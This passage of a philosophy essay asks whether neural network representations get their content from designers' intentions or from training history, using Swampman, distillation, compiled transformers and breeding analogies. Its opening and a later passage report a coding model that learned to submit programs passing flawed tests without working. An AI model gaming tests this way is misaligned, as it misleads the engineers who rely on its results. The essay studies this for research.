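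The coding model shows that retraining can correct behaviour without removing its source. When Beigi and colleagues began to reward the model for passing the complete tests, the rate of bad submissions fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent within 20 steps, and later to 3 per cent. But the model remained just as able to recognise gaps between the tests and the task. When the researchers brought back the flawed reward, bad submissions became frequent again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Deleting the internal patterns was an imperfect solution because it also made ordinary failures more common. An engineer would presumably want to keep the model's ability to tell that a program does not work and change how the model responds.

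Researchers have tried different repairs for the chest-drain shortcut. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* breaks a network's activity into 12,288 features and selects the 120 that best separate images with and without the disease. A language model then scores how likely each feature is to mark something other than the disease, and the researchers use the scores to control how much the classifier relies on such features. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) instead treats the shortcut as a fault in the classifier's probabilities. The disease is much more common among patients with drains, so a drain is real evidence, but the classifier gives it the wrong weight for the patients being assessed. The paper reports that correcting the probabilities beat every rival method by a large margin. That makes sense if the network represents both drains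 and lungs well enough but combines the information badly. The correction could not help a network that had no information about the lungs.

### What each account explains best

Defenders of the intention-based account can point out that intended targets explain why we call these results failures. The radio circuits earned high scores, and the bad programs passed the tests that determined the reward. If we looked only at what selection favoured, we would have to call both successes. The point is weaker for the CoinRun agent, because training rewarded it for reaching the coin, so running past the coin is a failure by that standard too.

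But calling the radio a failure requires only an intention about the whole circuit, which doesn't imply that any part of the circuit was about what Layzell intended. A system can also depart from what its engineers had in mind without failing. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes networks that might succeed by tracking features for which people have no concept yet. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. An "actually smart" Hans would have found a reliable method that nobody else understood. The engineers of such a network would get the result they wanted from states whose contents they could not have intended.

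Defenders of the training-history account can reply that selected targets explain what a system does next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the best evidence for this. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them to find a second object. They had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, many of which included colours or shapes it had never encountered.

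The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. They then tried to predict the choices from the training sequence alone. Their model describes each agent with just ten numbers, compared with the network's 4.8 million weights, and calculates how training would change them. It did better than a version that used only the most recent goal. It also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages, although the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one.

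This evidence strongly supports the importance of training, but not all of it supports selected functions. When an agent learns to find red crosses, redness and the cross shape occur together throughout training, as shine and heaviness did, so the reward does not favour one over the other. Agents still tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, which Brown and Young attribute to the kind of network they used. The coin tester likewise favoured shine because of its starting weights. A system's later behaviour depends on the whole process that produced it, including influences that gave nothing a function.

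An intention-based theorist can also accept all of these predictions. A mechanic who knows that a fuel gauge's wires are reversed can predict where the needle will point without concluding that "full" on this gauge means empty. To use the predictions against the intended content, a defender of the training-history account has to show that the network's states differ from the needle in a relevant way. The defender can reply that nobody assigned those states meanings one by one, as someone did when painting the dial, and that training gave them their own standard of correctness. That reply works only to the extent that the training distinguished one standard from another.

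## What if the history is missing, copied or replaced by hand-written weights?

The coin tester and the CoinRun agent both had a training history, though it left open what some of their states were about. But the same weights could in principle arise without any training. If content depends on history, two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states are about.

The human version of this case is Swampman. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes Davidson's conclusion that the replica has no thoughts, means nothing by the sounds it makes, and can't recognize his friends because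 it has never met them.

Many philosophers find this verdict hard to believe and count it against teleosemantics, which seems to imply it. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) gives an example that makes it easier to accept. Suppose a man has a heart attack, and at that moment an exact double of him forms by chance, clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man, because his heart is supposed to pump blood. But nothing in the double's past gives its "heart" the function of pumping, so the organ isn't failing to do anything. Lalor also quotes an opposing example from Christopher Boorse, who thought that if we discovered that lions had sprung into existence by chance, we would not give up all our claims about what their organs are for.

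### A trained model's weights by chance

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the thought experiment to language models. In their Swamp LLM case, a new model's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The new model has never received any data, but it would answer every question just as the trained model does. They conclude that the new model's states have no content.

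One reason given for denying that a chance duplicate has content is that, when it first exists, it has no causal or informational connection to the world. This reason would stop applying to a chance duplicate of Othello-GPT as soon as someone typed in a list of moves, because the duplicate would do the same arithmetic as the original and so would track the discs on the board.

Their other, better reason is that without selection or learning, the duplicate's states have no functions, so nothing determines which of its outputs are successes. Suppose a coin tester has, by chance, a weight of 1 on heaviness and 0 on shine, and a fault swaps the two. The fault would have damaged the tester if engineers had trained or designed it to detect heavy coins, but here it has only changed one arrangement of weights into another.

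In a second case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model goes through pre-training only, but by coincidence ends up with the same weights as a model that also went through post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the lucky model's states have whatever content pre-training can give them, but lack the content that the normal model's states owe to post-training. For example, human judges may have strengthened a state in the normal model because it favoured true answers over popular ones, while the same state in the lucky model came from some quirk of the pre-training text. We therefore have to ask which part of the training produced each state, not only whether the network has a training history.

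Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the duplicate's states functions. According to Landau and Keren, Shea similarly holds that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he learns from feedback. Lalor thinks the first feedback is enough. Suppose Swampman waves his hand at a fly that is bothering him, and keeps waving only as long as his eyes can follow it. Lalor argues that this feedback helps cause the states that control his hand to persist, and that content requires nothing more. Learning usually takes trial and error, but Swampman gets it right the first time, as someone might ride a bicycle on the first attempt.

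An ordinary conversation would not meet Lalor's condition for a language model, because answering a question doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning might meet it, even if the duplicate gets every answer right and the program makes no corrections. The weights then stay the same because the answers were right; the program would have changed them otherwise. This is some reason to think that training without errors can give a state a function. But weights that made no difference to the answers also stay the same, so we still need to know which ones stayed because of success. Many training programs make this easier by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, so a weight lasts only if corrections keep restoring it.

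### Copied, distilled and edited weights

Companies save a trained network's weights in a file and load them onto many machines, so nearly every conversation with a chatbot involves an exact copy. If copying erased a network's history, then under the training-history account almost no model in use would have content.

A copied network inherits the history of the original. The copy's weights have their values because the original's weights did, and the original got those values because of how earlier versions performed in training. If the training had gone differently, the copy would be different too. A chance duplicate doesn't depend on that training, even if the two files match in every digit. Copying doesn't add functions, so a feature that did nothing useful in the original has no function in the copies, however many there are. If a company rounds the weights to save memory, the copy inherits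 the history of whatever survives the rounding.

Distillation is less straightforward. Engineers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. They don't copy the teacher's weights, so the student has a training history of its own. Take as the teacher the coin tester that ended up with weights of 0.4 on heaviness and 0.6 on shine. It relied more on shine only because that weight started higher. The engineers now train a student on equal numbers of all four kinds of coin (heavy or light, shiny or dull), with the teacher's output as the correct answer. Averaged over these coins, the loss grows with the student's two weights at the rates a − 0.4 and b − 0.6. If both weights start at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5, one update gives

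new a = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25

new b = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

Further updates bring the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, making the student identical to its teacher. But the student relies more on shine than on heaviness because shine better predicted the answers it was trained to give. Both testers output −0.2 for a heavy coin that has tarnished. If the teacher's output is about heaviness, the teacher is wrong about this coin, but the student has done what its training rewarded.

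Whether the student is also wrong depends on what it inherits. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare language models to people who learn by testimony, and regard a model as one more link in a chain along which people pass on information. A student network could be a further link. A pupil whose teacher tells her that Sydney is the capital of Australia ends up with a false belief about Australia, not a true belief about her teacher. A large student model that has also learned from ordinary text may be like this pupil. The small coin tester differs from her because it has learned only from the teacher's numbers, which gives us more reason to say that its output is about the teacher's verdict. On the intention-based account, both testers are wrong, because the engineers wanted both to detect heavy coins.

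The student inherits at most a standard for its outputs. The units in its middle layers need not correspond to any in the teacher, so they get their functions from the student's own training.

Engineers can also edit a trained network's weights directly. Suppose someone alters a chatbot so that a state that used to make it favour Australian cities now makes it favour Austrian ones. The edit doesn't change the weights that produce the state, so the state still occurs when a question is about Australia, and training still explains why. On the training-history account, the state is still about Australia, but the chatbot now uses it badly. The new connection has no past successes, so any function it has comes from the editor's intentions. Different parts of an edited network can therefore have different histories. If later training keeps the new connection because it helps, that connection acquires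 a training history too.

### A network compiled from a program

Some networks have no training history because people worked out their weights in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The programming language's operations match what a transformer's layers can do. The compiler gives each variable its own labelled place in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, then builds the network from a library of hand-engineered parts.

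One of these programs calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One layer sets a variable called is_x to 1 for each x and 0 for any other letter, and a later layer averages these values. The results for the string "xacx" are as follows.

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Now imagine that other engineers train a network on strings paired with the correct fractions, without planning any of its parts, and that it arrives at the same weights. Lindner and colleagues say that a network could in principle learn weights like these. The compiled network then has intentions behind its parts and no training, and the trained network has the reverse. (Even the compiler leaves some details to rules of thumb, and two of the four layers in this network do nothing.)

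On a strict intention-based account, only the compiled network has a state about whether a letter is an x, because only there did someone stipulate what the state means, while on a strict training-history account only the trained network has such a state. More generous versions give both networks the same content. If people use the trained network to calculate fractions, its state has a deployment function because it contributes to that use. Shea counts deliberate design as a source of functions, and on Millikan's view the compiled state can inherit a function from the programmer's purpose.

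This difference does not seem to explain anything about the networks' behaviour. Suppose a fault sets is_x to 1 at the letter c. Both networks will then give 2/3 and 3/4 for the last two letters instead of 1/3 and 1/2. We can explain the wrong fractions in both networks by saying that the state misrepresented c as an x, and this explanation is equally good however the state got its content. The source of the content does explain why the state is there. Knowing the source also lets an engineer decide whether to look for the cause of a persistent fault in the program or in the training data.

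Lindner and colleagues also added some training to their compiled networks. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to compress the list of numbers into a shorter one. The training penalised any difference from the original network's final output and from the output of each of its layers. The letter-counting network performed no worse with 6 numbers than with 14.

A network that sorts numbers was still almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original recorded where each number should go by setting one of several entries to 1, while the compressed network seemed to use the size of a single entry. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer exactly right.

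This counts against the view that a programmer's stipulation permanently fixes what each entry means. If it did, some entries would often be wrong even though the network sorts almost perfectly. It is much more plausible that the compressed network still represents where each number should go, but in a code that nobody stipulated.

### Do chance duplicates matter?

Defenders of teleosemantics usually reply that intuitions about Swampman are weak evidence against it. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* summarises David Papineau's version, which compares teleosemantics to the theory that water is H₂O. Our ability to imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water doesn't refute that theory. Millikan argues that science needs categories whose members are alike for a reason. People resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history, whereas Swampman resembles them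 by accident, so he may not belong to the same category.

The reply is reasonable for a whole person or a large language model. If each of a hundred billion weights could take 65,536 values with equal probability, the chance of matching them all, written as a decimal, would have more than 480 billion zeros after the point. But a simple device could plausibly be duplicated by chance. If the coin tester's two weights each start at random at one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, any given pair will turn up about once in 121 tries. Networks whose weights are compiled rather than trained also exist already. So a theory of content for artifacts can't dismiss all such cases as fantasy.

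Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts that Swampman is not a counterexample to teleosemantics, but uses him to test whether scientific explanations need history. Neuroscientists sometimes remove a brain area to see whether performance on a task suffers, and Richmond proposes removing history from explanations in the same way. If Davidson were sent to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without the scientists knowing which was which, both teams would study memory and navigation with the usual methods. Richmond sees no reason why either team's models would predict or explain less. If that is right, explanations that appeal to representations don't depend on a history of selection, and we shouldn't define representation in terms of one.

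The same test applies to the compiled and trained networks. Two teams of interpretability researchers would get identical results from identical weights, since their probes and interventions involve only the network and its inputs. Researchers already do something similar. Lindner and colleagues built their compiler so that others could check interpretability tools on networks whose workings they know, and they report that Conmy and colleagues have used it to evaluate an automatic method of finding circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. This would be of little use if the explanations worked only for trained networks.

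Richmond's argument is convincing about how a system works, but less so about which of its outputs are mistakes. The sorting program, for example, is meant for lists without repeated numbers. If a list contains two 4s, the network assigns both to the same position, and the output is not properly sorted. A team with only the weights could predict this and explain how it happens. But the team would need the programmer's specification or, for the trained network, the training data to know whether the network has made a mistake or received an input it was never meant to handle.

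Richmond answers a similar objection by saying that scientists can describe behaviour simply as a pattern, or as a success in some sense that doesn't involve selection. They can, but then they have to base the standard of success on something other than selection. If they choose a standard to suit their own interests, two teams could choose different standards for the same network.

### Can functions do without history?

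Some philosophers hold that content depends on function but try to explain function without history. The forum post distinguishes things that some process has optimized from things whose structure we can predict well by assuming that they serve a purpose. If being the second kind of thing is enough for meaning, Swampman's thoughts would have meaning, but so would a cloud of gas whose particles happened to spell out "1+1=2". One commenter replies that Swampman has parts that produce states and parts that use them, while nothing in the gas produces the pattern for anything else to use. A chance duplicate of a neural network also has both kinds of parts, but this doesn't determine what their states are supposed to be about.

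*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) presents a problem for theories of this kind. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a state represents a condition only if some system regulates the state so that it would change if it failed to match the condition. On Nanay's, certain states that guide action represent something when carrying information about it would increase the organism's fitness. Both theories depend on what would happen, so they have to specify under what circumstances.

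If the circumstances are the actual ones, states lose their content too easily. A blindfolded person's visual system can't correct its states to match the room, so on Schroeder's theory those states would lose their content. But people can visualise things or hallucinate in the dark. Similarly, while a fuel gauge's float is jammed, nothing would move the needle to the right level, so the needle would have no content and could not be wrong about the fuel.

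The alternative is to ask what would happen in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water without the film. But we also need to explain why daylight and healthy eyes are the standard conditions for vision. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that everything works as designed in those conditions, and that an organism's design depends on its history, most plausibly on past selection. If so, a theory meant to do without history would still depend on it.

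Hundertmark considers a few replies. The least promising is to accept that content comes and goes so easily. A defender could instead look for standard conditions that don't depend on history, or appeal to what things of a certain type do. But the appeal to types would face Nanay's objection to historical theories of function, that they can't sort traits into types without circularity. Cao describes another proposal, on which a trait's function is what it is *now* under selection pressure to do. This could work for a network during training, but once its weights are fixed, it is under no such pressure unless we count the pressure it would be under if training resumed. Someone would then have to specify the training objective.

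The people who use an artifact can decide which conditions are standard for it, whatever its history, but this solution isn't available for organisms. For example, a driver can take a freely moving float as the standard for her fuel gauge without knowing anything about where gauges come from. The drawback is that the gauge's content then derives from her purposes.

### When someone adopts the duplicate

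The intention-based account therefore has its own version of the Swampman problem. Suppose a faulty disk fills up by chance with the weights of a trained chatbot. As long as nobody has made or used this network for any purpose, its states have no content on this account either.

Then a technician finds the file and discovers that it answers questions, and her company starts selling it as a service. The network gains a function because the company relies on it, just as a coin detector that reached Panama by mistake could gain one from new owners. On the deployment account, the network's states also acquire functions by contributing to its answers, so they can now misrepresent. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that people can impose meaning on the products of chance, but they count this meaning as extrinsic because it depends on an interpreter. On a stricter version of the intention-based account,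 a particular state has content only if someone intends that state to indicate something, so adopting the whole network is not enough.

Adoption can also start a history of selection. If the technician would have deleted the file if its answers had been bad, its performance explains why it still exists. An engineer could make coin testers in the same way, by drawing pairs of weights at random, trying each pair on some coins and keeping the first that works. The tester she keeps may have the same weights as a chance duplicate, but she selected it for what it does. As with the balanced tools, we still have to ask whether she would have kept the tester if a particular state had not carried its information. If she would have rejected it, her choice supplies both a purpose and a history of selection.

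## Could both sources fix content together?

An engineer who draws coin testers at random and keeps the first one that works gives it both a purpose and a history. Engineers who train a large network do the same through many decisions. They choose the data and the training objective, write the instructions for human raters, and decide which trained version to release.

Even a technical choice, such as which scoring formula to use in training, can affect what a network learns. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit that estimates the probability that a loan applicant is high risk. If an applicant is high risk, an estimate of 0.001 is worse than one of 0.01. The penalty for the worse estimate is less than 2 per cent larger under the Brier score, a common formula, but 50 per cent larger under log loss, so a program trained with log loss is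 more likely to avoid extreme errors.

Designers' intentions are therefore among the causes of a network's training history. To find out whether they also help constitute the network's contents, we can change only the intentions, as we did with the rat's experimenter. Imagine two companies that train networks from the same starting weights on the same data. Both tell raters to prefer accurate answers, and the raters happen to make the same choices. One company wants its customers to know the truth, while the other wants to win its customers' trust so that it can sell them insurance, and thinks accuracy is the cheapest way to do that. The finished networks are identical, and so are the corrections that produced them. If a certain state is about Australia because of those corrections, it is about Australia in both networks. In that case, the companies' intentions affected its content only through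 the choices they led to.

A combined view has to give intentions a larger part than this.

### Selection in a wider sense

One way to combine the sources is to treat deliberate choice as a kind of selection. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot did this in papers from 1899 and 1900, discussed in Garson's *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2020). Goblot observed that a blood cell takes up both carbon monoxide and oxygen, but that only taking up oxygen is its function, because that is what the cell is made for. As Garson reads him, a function is an advantage that explains why one possibility became real and another did not. Goblot considered a designer's choice a kind of selection too. The designer compares possibilities in thought, which is quicker and takes fewer resources than actually trying them out, as natural selection does.

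On this view, choosing a data set, correcting a weight and releasing the best of five versions are all forms of selection, and each can give something a function. Karen Neander's work is compatible with a similar idea. According to Garson, her analysis of biological function covers only natural selection, and she mentions a wider theory without developing it. But in *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi cite another of her papers to support the idea that designers may give parts their functions by consciously selecting them.

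Garson objects that Goblot's definition fails to distinguish actual advantages from expected ones. The eyespots on a butterfly's wings spread because they actually drew attacks away from vital organs. When Samuel Henshall invented the twist corkscrew in 1795, no such corkscrew had ever opened a bottle. He chose the design because he expected it to work. Garson also doubts that an artifact gets its function from its designer's comparison of alternatives. If God designed the world, he would have known what to make without considering alternatives, and his creations would still have had functions.

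This objection matters most when the expected advantage never occurs. Suppose a company tells raters to prefer longer answers because it wrongly believes that longer answers are more accurate. Training then strengthens a state that makes answers longer. The company chose its instructions to improve accuracy, but the corrections favoured the state because it added length. Both count as selection for an advantage in Goblot's sense, so the state has two functions under his definition, which gives no way to choose between them. Garson's distinction at least lets us separate the effect the state actually had from the one the company only hoped for.

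But people can also select for actual advantages. Garson requires a history in which things last or multiply because of some effect they actually had, and a person who tests things before keeping them can provide that history. The coin tester that rejected a heavy but tarnished coin would have accepted it if the tester's starting weights had been swapped. If the engineers build both versions, try them on tarnished coins and release the one that accepts them, they have selected it for something it did. Their test favoured heaviness over shine, which training never did, so the released tester's history counts against reading its output as being about shine.

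A program that automatically released the tester with the better score would have had the same effect, so the engineers' intention may still be only a cause. However, their intention could add something if every heavy coin in the test was also genuine. The results then don't show whether the engineers kept this tester for detecting heavy coins or genuine ones, but their reason for keeping it may settle this. Both sources would then help fix the content, since the test rules out shine and the engineers' reason would settle whether the content is heaviness or genuineness. But this works only for the output, because the engineers were judging only that and had no reason for keeping one hidden state rather than another.

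### What breeders select without seeing it

Plant and animal breeding is a good test for combined views, because breeders have clear intentions and selection produces much of the change in the organisms. Eaton calls organisms that people have shaped this way "living artifacts". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they include many of the plants and animals we encounter every day.

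Eaton's example is the Basset Hound. People bred it to track small game, which explains its short legs and its long, scent-trapping ears. Breeders could see how well a dog tracked, but not the cells in its nose or the circuits in its brain. By letting only the best trackers mate, they also selected whatever mechanisms made those dogs track well. On the etiological theory, these mechanisms have the function of helping the dog track, even though no breeder knew they existed.

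Dog breeding resembles the case of a company that wants good answers and ends up with internal states that nobody planned. In both cases, people set the standard, and performance determines which hidden mechanisms survive. Useless or harmful features can also arise as side effects. For example, a Basset's ears let in so little air that they easily become infected, though nobody bred the dogs for ear infections.

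Eaton thinks a maker's intention is usually a good guide to an artifact's function, since makers tend to know why they keep one thing and discard another. But on Eaton's view the intention does not constitute the function. A breeder who wants good trackers might always pick the puppies with the longest ears, wrongly believing that longer ears improve tracking. After many generations, the dogs would have enormous ears and track no better than before. The breeder intended the extra length to help with tracking, but the dogs have it because it impressed him. Breeding can therefore produce the same conflict as the raters' instructions did, even when one person both intends and selects.

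The analogy with training is imperfect. A breeder accepts or rejects a whole dog, so a useless gene can survive for generations in a line of good trackers. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each weight, so the survival of any part of the network depends more closely on what it contributes.

A dog's nose was for smelling long before anyone bred dogs, whereas a network's random starting weights have no function. Post-training is closer to breeding, because it modifies a network whose states may already have functions. Hundertmark and colleagues describe a similar change in the eye. A simple patch of light-sensitive cells became folded, which made it sensitive to the direction of light. They regard this directional sensitivity as at first a lucky side effect, since the patch's function was to detect light. It became a function once selection had favoured the fold for it.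 Likewise, a state that began by helping to predict text would not get a new function from helping to please a rater until that effect explained why the state was still there.

The most important difference between Bassets and networks appears after a network is released. Few people in the United States hunt with Bassets now, and Eaton says that breeders preserve the long ears mainly because they are cute. The ears have acquired a new function without changing shape, because breeders still choose which dogs mate. A released network's weights don't change when customers find a new use for it. The new use has no selective effect unless the company retrains the network, or keeps it in service when it would otherwise have withdrawn it.

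### Intentions for the whole, training for the parts

Breeding also suggests a division of labour. People decided what the Basset was for, while selection determined the functions of the parts of its nose. Similarly, designers' and users' intentions might fix a network's system-level functions while training fixes its component-level ones. This is attractive because it assigns to each source the functions that source best explains. A company's purposes explain why its chatbot answers customers' questions, but not why one of its internal states responds to Australia.

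When the language model that learned to pass incomplete tests submits a program that passes but doesn't work, it presumably fails at what its engineers wanted it for. One of its internal states may still be correct, if training selected that state for registering that the tests will accept the program. These two judgements are compatible because they are about different things. The engineers can use this division to see that the state is accurate and that the fault is in what they rewarded.

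However, a part gets its function by contributing to something larger, so this state's function depends on what it was supposed to contribute to. If it was supposed to contribute to working programs, the engineers' intentions help determine its function, and the account again relies on deployment functions. If it was supposed to contribute to passing the tests, the whole model has a function that comes from training, and intentions do not fix everything at the system level. A defender would do better to choose the second option and use the engineers' intentions only to judge the model as a whole. But then the two sources do not fix any content together, because training alone determines what the model's parts are about, while intentions determine only whether the model has succeeded.

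The division is also unclear for outputs. The coin tester's output state is one of its parts, and training corrected it directly, but it is also what the engineers built the whole tester to produce. When the tester rejects a tarnished coin, we can't use the division to decide which source to consult. Some parts also have designers. An engineer may add a filter to a chatbot to catch insults, and later training may make it block every complaint. Under a strict division, blocking complaints is now the filter's function, simply because the filter is a part. It would be more reasonable to ask why this particular part is there, but here the engineer's purpose and the later training are both good answers.

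### Paradigm and marginal features

Artiga's theory already includes both sources. A paradigm function has to explain why people reproduced things of that type, and it also has to be what someone in control of the thing intends. A marginal function meets only one of these conditions.

A network's internal states can meet the first condition even if the network had no rivals during training, because Artiga does not require competition between variants. He says his umbrella would have the same function if no other kind had ever existed. The condition does require reproduction, though, and Artiga holds that the first item of a new kind has no function if nobody intended one for it. On a strict reading, a state nobody planned has no function until the company copies the network, and then only if people copied it partly because of what that state does. A more generous reading would treat each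 training update as reproduction, since it makes a new version of the network from the last one.

| Part and effect | Does someone intend it? | Did the part persist or spread because of it? | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that catches insults, which the company keeps because it works | Yes | Yes | Paradigm |
| A state that registers that a question is about Australia | No | Yes | Marginal |
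| A connection that an engineer has just edited by hand | Yes | Not yet | Marginal |
| The slight influence of shine left over from a coin tester's starting weights | No | No | None |

Most states inside a large network would belong in the second row. A state can move to the first row if someone discovers what it does and starts relying on it to do that.

But people may start relying on a state for something else. Perhaps training favoured a state because it helped the model predict what liars say in stories, and a safety team now uses it as a sign that the model itself is hiding something. Each of these effects meets one condition, so the state has two marginal functions. If the state then occurs while the model is writing a story about a liar and hiding nothing, it is right by the standard of training but wrong by the safety team's. Artiga's theory doesn't rank the two functions, so it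 doesn't resolve the conflict. Artiga objects that Millikan and the anthropologist Dan Sperber, like Preston, give ordinary artifacts two functions with the same content. Their approach does look redundant when the functions agree, but when they disagree it describes the situation at least as well as a single scale does.

### Reference without the human details

Cappelen and Dever start from theories of reference, which explain how words come to be about things. They favour externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Saul Kripke's version, someone first attaches a name to a person or thing, and others then pass the name on, each intending to use it as the previous speaker did. This would explain how someone whose only belief about Peano is false can still refer to him.

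SmartCredit does not fit this account as it stands, because it never points at anything and has no intentions about words. Cappelen and Dever think this shows only that philosophers based their theories on human beings. They propose removing the details peculiar to humans and keeping the underlying pattern. It is hard to know how much to remove, since a theory that says only that content depends on some relation to the environment would be uninformative.

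For SmartCredit, they suggest that training can do the job of naming. People label past borrowers as high or low risk, and training rewards the program for matching the labels. This anchors its output to the property of being high risk.

The labels have both a training history and an intention behind them, and the two can differ. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels thousands of old cases and mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. On one version of the theory, the output is about whatever property all the cases with a given label share, so it means something like "high risk, or one of A, B and C", which is the disjunction problem again. On another version, the output is about the property Pat meant to mark, so it means "high risk" and three of the labels were wrong.

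Cappelen and Dever's stop sign detector raises a similar problem. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can lead an image classifier to make serious mistakes. This suggests that the classifier is responding to some complicated property that most of the stop sign images in its training set happened to share. Shared properties alone may not determine whether its output is about that property or about stop signs, but the labeller's intention can.

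The version that appeals to Pat's intention combines the two sources more fully than the other views considered here, because the intention picks out a property and training connects the output to it. This version also gives an answer when the sources conflict. If the engineers meant their labels to mark heaviness, the coin tester's output is about heaviness, and it is wrong about the tarnished coin. Both would still be true if a technician had connected the labels to the shine sensor by mistake, because that would have made the tester less accurate without changing what its output was about.

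The same reasoning applies when the makers' beliefs are false. Suppose Pat is convinced that everyone who rents a home will default, and so labels all renters as high risk. Pat can be wrong about what high-risk borrowers are like and still mean high risk, just as the speaker who is wrong about Peano still means Peano. The trained program's output is then a claim about risk that is wrong for many renters, rather than a correct statement about who rents.

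Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that goes on adjusting its categories after training, until it often disagrees with its original labels. It might have become better than its makers at recognising cancer, in which case its disagreements with the labels are not errors. It might instead have found a medically more useful category, or begun to track a meaningless feature of the blood. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many questions of this sort have no answer until people settle on a way of interpreting such systems.

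This view is much less informative about hidden states. Nobody labels them, so no labeller's intention can determine what they are about. If engineers believe that a unit in SmartCredit registers an applicant's income, but it has only ever registered her postcode, their belief does not make the unit wrong about her income. Cappelen and Dever concentrate on outputs and leave most internal states for later work. They turn to teleosemantics to explain how SmartCredit applies "high risk" to a particular applicant. They suggest that the relevant function might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever helps the system to survive, or from the goals of the people and the system together, but they don't choose among these.

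Even for outputs, an intention can't fix content without some contribution from training. If the technician had connected the labels to a random number generator, the engineers would still have meant them to mark heaviness, but it is hard to believe that the tester's output would be about heaviness. Cappelen and Dever make a related point in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* about a man who claims, based on the position of its quartz crystals, that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. They are willing to accept unfamiliar sources of content, and suggest that the way an archive extracted text from websites might help to determine what a language model trained on that text means. But they require some explanation of how a proposed source could give rise to content, and there is none for the crystals. Similarly, the intention to mark heaviness can't give the output its content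 unless the labels are connected closely enough to heaviness, and the theory doesn't specify how close the connection must be.

Cappelen and Dever recommend settling such choices by adopting the theory of content that would give us, as interpreters, the most knowledge. The original coin tester's output always follows the coin's shine, so someone who took it to be about shine would never be misled, while someone who took it to be about heaviness would be wrong about every tarnished coin. But a shopkeeper who wants to avoid slugs has little use for knowledge about shine, and if tarnished coins are rare, she will learn more of what she needs by taking the output to be about heaviness. Cappelen and Dever accept that the best theory may depend on the environment and on what people plan to do with the output. Their principle can therefore settle a conflict between intention and training, but the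 result may differ between the shopkeeper and someone who collects shiny coins.
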